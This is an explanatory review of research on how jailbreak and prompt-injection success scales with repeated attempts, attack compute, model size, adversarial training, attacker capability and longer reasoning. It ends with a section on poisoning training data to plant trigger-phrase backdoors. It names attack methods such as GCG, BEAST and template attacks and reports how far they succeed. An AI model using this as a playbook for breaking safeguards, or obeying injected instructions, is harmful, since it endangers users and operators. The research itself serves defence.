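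Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, multiply the power law by an exponential term, so that failure after N attempts falls as N^(−ν)·e^(−μN). The term appears when even the most resistant request has some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer. If that minimum is 1%, μ is about 0.01, and with ν = 1 the exponential term dominates after roughly 100 attempts. In their experiments, whether success grew this fast depended on how strong the attack was relative to the model. It did for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under optimised attacks, but growth stayed close to a power law when they attacked a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5.

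In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) rejects both the fixed exponent and the exponential regime, and proposes that the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across requests. Very resistant requests would then be rarer than any power law implies, and the exponent would keep rising roughly in proportion to log N. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

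Biroli attributes the crossover to the size of the test set. An average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials, and once the attack has succeeded on almost every request, the hardest one determines the curve, which then falls exponentially. If so, the crossover should come later when the test set is larger, and Biroli found that it did in random subsets of different sizes drawn from the 400 requests.

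| Account | Most resistant requests | Average failure after N attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | p thins out towards zero as a power law | N^(−α), with α fixed |
| Halder and colleagues (strong attack) | p has a minimum above zero | N^(−ν)·e^(−μN) |
| Biroli | p thins out faster than any power law | N^(−ν), with ν rising with log N |

In Biroli's main test, fits on up to 100 variations of each request predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 variations, with a typical error of a factor of about 1.2. The beta model, fitted to the same range, was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. This is good evidence for a drifting exponent, but it is narrow, because Biroli fitted only five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and showed the long extrapolation for just two, both from the Qwen family. The fits also used 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000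 per request, which is three times the number of attempts being forecast. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an attacker can't do through an ordinary chat service, though a smaller test that changed the text gave similar results.

The earlier studies give some support to Biroli. If the exponent rises with N, forecasts that assume a fixed exponent should underestimate later success. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did so for the most vulnerable models, and Feng and colleagues' predictions were too low in 9 of 12 settings. However, a small test set would produce the same bias, so these errors are evidence against a fixed exponent but don't show which alternative is right. In Halder's favor, p may still have a real minimum for weak models under strong attack. Only larger test sets can settle this. If the minimum is real, the exponential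 fall would begin at about the same point however many requests the researchers added.

For most purposes, the choice of formula matters less than how far it is extrapolated. The fixed exponent is accurate enough to be useful when extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000. On the smaller Qwen model, Biroli's formula and the beta model were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and they differed only once the failure rate was below 0.1%.

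### What counts as a success

All these curves depend on a judge, usually another model, that decides whether an answer is harmful. More attempts give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts that all produced harmless answers.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, had Llama 2-7B answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak applied. The success rate was 100% under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and 50% when a Qwen3 model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The researchers state that all the judges scored the same answers, but their records of which answers each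 judge received are incomplete.

For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, the gap was even wider, at 96.0% against 2.7%. Many of the apparent successes on one model were only translations of the request back into English. A third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, counted 62.7% of the translation attacks as successes but found none for an attack based on fictional scenarios, where the Qwen3 judge found 37.3%, so the judges can't simply be ranked from strict to lenient.

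Human checks help show which figures to trust. Biroli had two automated judges score the same answers, and one flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the other flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit, only 14% of the first judge's flagged answers were harmful, compared with 79% of the second's. The exponent drifted under both judges, so the shape of the curve seems more reliable than its height. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand, which made their success rates more credible but distorted the ends of some curves. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the attack had stopped at answers that the reviewers later ruled harmless, creating a plateau that could be mistaken for a limit on the attack.

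Developers have begun to report both success per attempt and success over many attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in some, but fewer than half, of the biological and chemical weapons scenarios, and in most of the scenarios in other areas. Because the attacker adapts to the model's replies, its attempts are not independent, and (1−p)^N does not give the probability that all N fail.

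Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives similar figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario had carried the same 17.8% risk, 200 independent attempts would have broken practically all of them, so the scenarios probably differed widely in difficulty. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

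## Whether bigger models and more defensive training make attacks harder

Attackers gain from longer prompts and more attempts, but developers can build a larger model or use more computing power to train it to resist attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much each defense helps when attackers also use more computing power.

### Classifiers as a test bed

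The researchers used ten Pythia models, an open family built for studying scale, and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each model's output layer to make it a classifier that chooses between two labels. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The six classification tasks were to spot spam, judge whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests.

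An attack on a classifier clearly succeeds if it makes the model mislabel an example that it had labelled correctly. Tests on chatbots depend on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, and small chatbots often fail to refuse even without an attack. Only the chat models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the harmful requests. But even the smallest classifier was more than 85% accurate on four of the six tasks, so the researchers could compare classifiers across three orders of magnitude in size.

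All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. RandomToken tries random strings until one works. GCG uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, so the attacker needs access to the model's parameters. BEAST builds the string one token at a time and needs only the model's outputs.

### Size without defensive training

On film reviews, GCG almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no clear difference on word lengths. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were just as inconsistent. Robustness rose steadily with size on the refusal task, but the chat models had already had safety training, so this result does not isolate the effect of size. Greater size can also make attacks easier, as it did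 with many-shot jailbreaking.

Attack compute had a much more regular effect. Success rose smoothly with it for every attack and model size. Howe and colleagues fitted

p/(1 − p) = B·κ^a,

where p is the attack success rate, κ is the attack compute, and B and a are constants for each model and task. When p is small, this is close to the power law p = B·κ^a. If a were 0.5, for example, raising the success rate from 1% to 2% would take about four times the compute. Larger models often had a smaller a, which means that extra compute gained the attacker less, but there were exceptions. Under BEAST on spam, a grew with model size.

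### Adversarial training

The defence was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. In each round, the researchers used the current model to attack 200 more examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

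Larger models needed fewer rounds of defensive training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more compute on a large model that the total was higher. Where large models started out more robust, they stayed more robust, but training did not widen the gap.

Developers rarely know which attack they will face, so it matters whether protection carries over from one attack to others. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the GCG string came 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, training did not reliably protect any model. This is a serious weakness, since only the string's position had changed.

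### The offence-defence balance

Howe and colleagues estimated A, the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate, against each model at successive stages of adversarial training. They plotted A against D, the compute spent on adversarial training up to that stage, on logarithmic axes, where a line with slope s is the power law A = k·D^s. If the defender doubles D, the attacker must multiply A by 2^s to keep succeeding 2% of the time.

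If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its compute to keep the same success rate when the slope is 1, but needs only 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much when the slope is 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much compute forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double their compute. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

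The researchers still think defenders could eventually win, because the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left. Suppose the slope is 0.5, and a developer uses 100 times more compute for adversarial training and switches to a larger model whose line is 20 times higher. The compute needed for an attack then rises 200-fold, more than the 100-fold increase in compute for adversarial training.

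This extrapolation is weak. To keep compute similar across model sizes, the researchers gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5. The lines for the largest models, which matter most for the forecast, therefore cover the fewest rounds. D also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. A measures the compute needed to attack a single input, whereas adversarial training protects every input. An attacker who found one string that worked on many inputs could use less compute per input, but the researchers optimised a new string for each input.

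Other limits of the study may make it understate how well defenders can do. GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples, and Howe and colleagues note that more efficient methods might steepen the slope in the defender's favour. They also did not combine adversarial training with other defences, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs.

Earlier work on image classifiers found that scale alone was not enough to make them robust. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) fitted accuracy under attack as a power law in training compute with an exponent of 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and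 that matching people on a standard set of small images would take about 10^30 operations.

### Expensive and cheap attacks

Tests that allow a fixed number of attempts don't account for how much compute each attempt takes, although one step of GCG can involve running the model on more than a hundred candidate strings. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead measured the compute an attacker needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. On Qwen2.5 chat models, they compared GCG with a low-compute attack that puts the request into ready-made templates.

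| | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: compute for 50% success (trillion operations) | 20.0 | 399.7 |
| GCG: success within 10 steps | 99% | 73% |
| Templates: compute for 50% success (trillion operations) | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| Templates: success within 10 steps | 99% | 94% |

The researchers concluded that size protects well against compute-heavy attacks and hardly at all against those that need little compute. The second claim is well supported, but the first is easy to overstate. Each GCG step runs the target model many times, and a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much compute to run. That accounts for most of the twentyfold increase in compute and leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for greater resistance. The fall in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resisted GCG, though only over ten steps,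 whereas Howe and colleagues ran up to 128.

More training did not always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. Templates succeeded on every request to the base model. Their success rate fell to 50% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 67% after DPO and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety was easier to break with GCG than the ordinary version (a 67% success rate, compared with 36%) and barely harder to break with templates (83%, compared with 86%). Its safety training had used attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings do not resemble. Howe's experiments also found that protection was weakest against attacks unlike those used in training.

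### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers can also use language models, which keep improving. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack other models, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. For each pair, they recorded the share of 50 harmful requests that succeeded within 25 attempts, using the best of four attack methods. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

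To compare scores, the researchers used the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The capability gap δ is the attacker's logit minus the target's. Across most targets, the median fit was

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

The formula predicts that the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%, would succeed on 71% of requests to a target scoring 38%, 31% to a target as capable as itself, and 7% to a target scoring 82%. It also implies that a model already in use becomes easier to break as better attackers are released, even if the model never changes.

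When fitted to Qwen2.5 targets alone, the curve closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. However, four early Llama models were much more robust than the curve predicted from their scores, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Newer models tend to be both more capable and better defended, so part of what looks like an effect of capability may come from defensive training.

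Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models surpass them. They treated a person as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. This assumption is crude because people learn from each success and reuse what worked on other requests.

Two public competitions suggest the forecast is too optimistic. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports little or no consistent relation between a model's capability and its robustness. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 prompt injection attempts against AI agents. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models and depended more on model family and training method than on capability. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on the others, but attacks that worked on less robust models rarely worked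 on the most robust ones.

### Longer reasoning before an answer

Developers can also spend more compute when the model answers. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, and developers can let them do so for longer without retraining. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, both long superseded. The tests included arithmetic problems with inserted text meant to produce a wrong answer, and web pages containing hidden instructions. In most tests, attack success fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, with no adversarial training on the tasks.

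Longer reasoning hardly helped, however, when an attacking model could rephrase harmful requests. The researchers attributed this more to ambiguous rules than to weak defences, since the model may be allowed to answer a request once its harmful intent has been removed.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at all three levels in between. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so the trend is suggestive at best. However, attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long on a particular problem, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

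Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same pattern in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. There was no clear gain for harmful requests.

They also found that the benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. When they checked the reasoning for unsafe content, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range, partly because a longer text has more places for something unsafe to appear. How much unsafe content in the reasoning matters depends on the attacker's aim. A secret password revealed in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer leaves it out, whereas an injected instruction may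 do no harm if the model mentions it in its reasoning but doesn't follow it.

In OpenAI's own tests, longer reasoning also did little against altered images, cutting the success of such attacks only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), who point this out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, proposed that reasoning helps only when a model can already understand the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. To test this, they adversarially trained the image-processing part of an open reasoning model. Longer reasoning added little robustness before this training and much more afterwards. If they are right, longer reasoning cannot replace adversarial training, because its benefit depends on that training.

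### Poisoned training data

Some attackers target the training data instead of the finished model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect it from the attack, as it would have if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. Gibberish is relatively harmless, and in a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted language-switching behaviour, so it is unclear how well more dangerous behaviour would survive the rest of a model's training.
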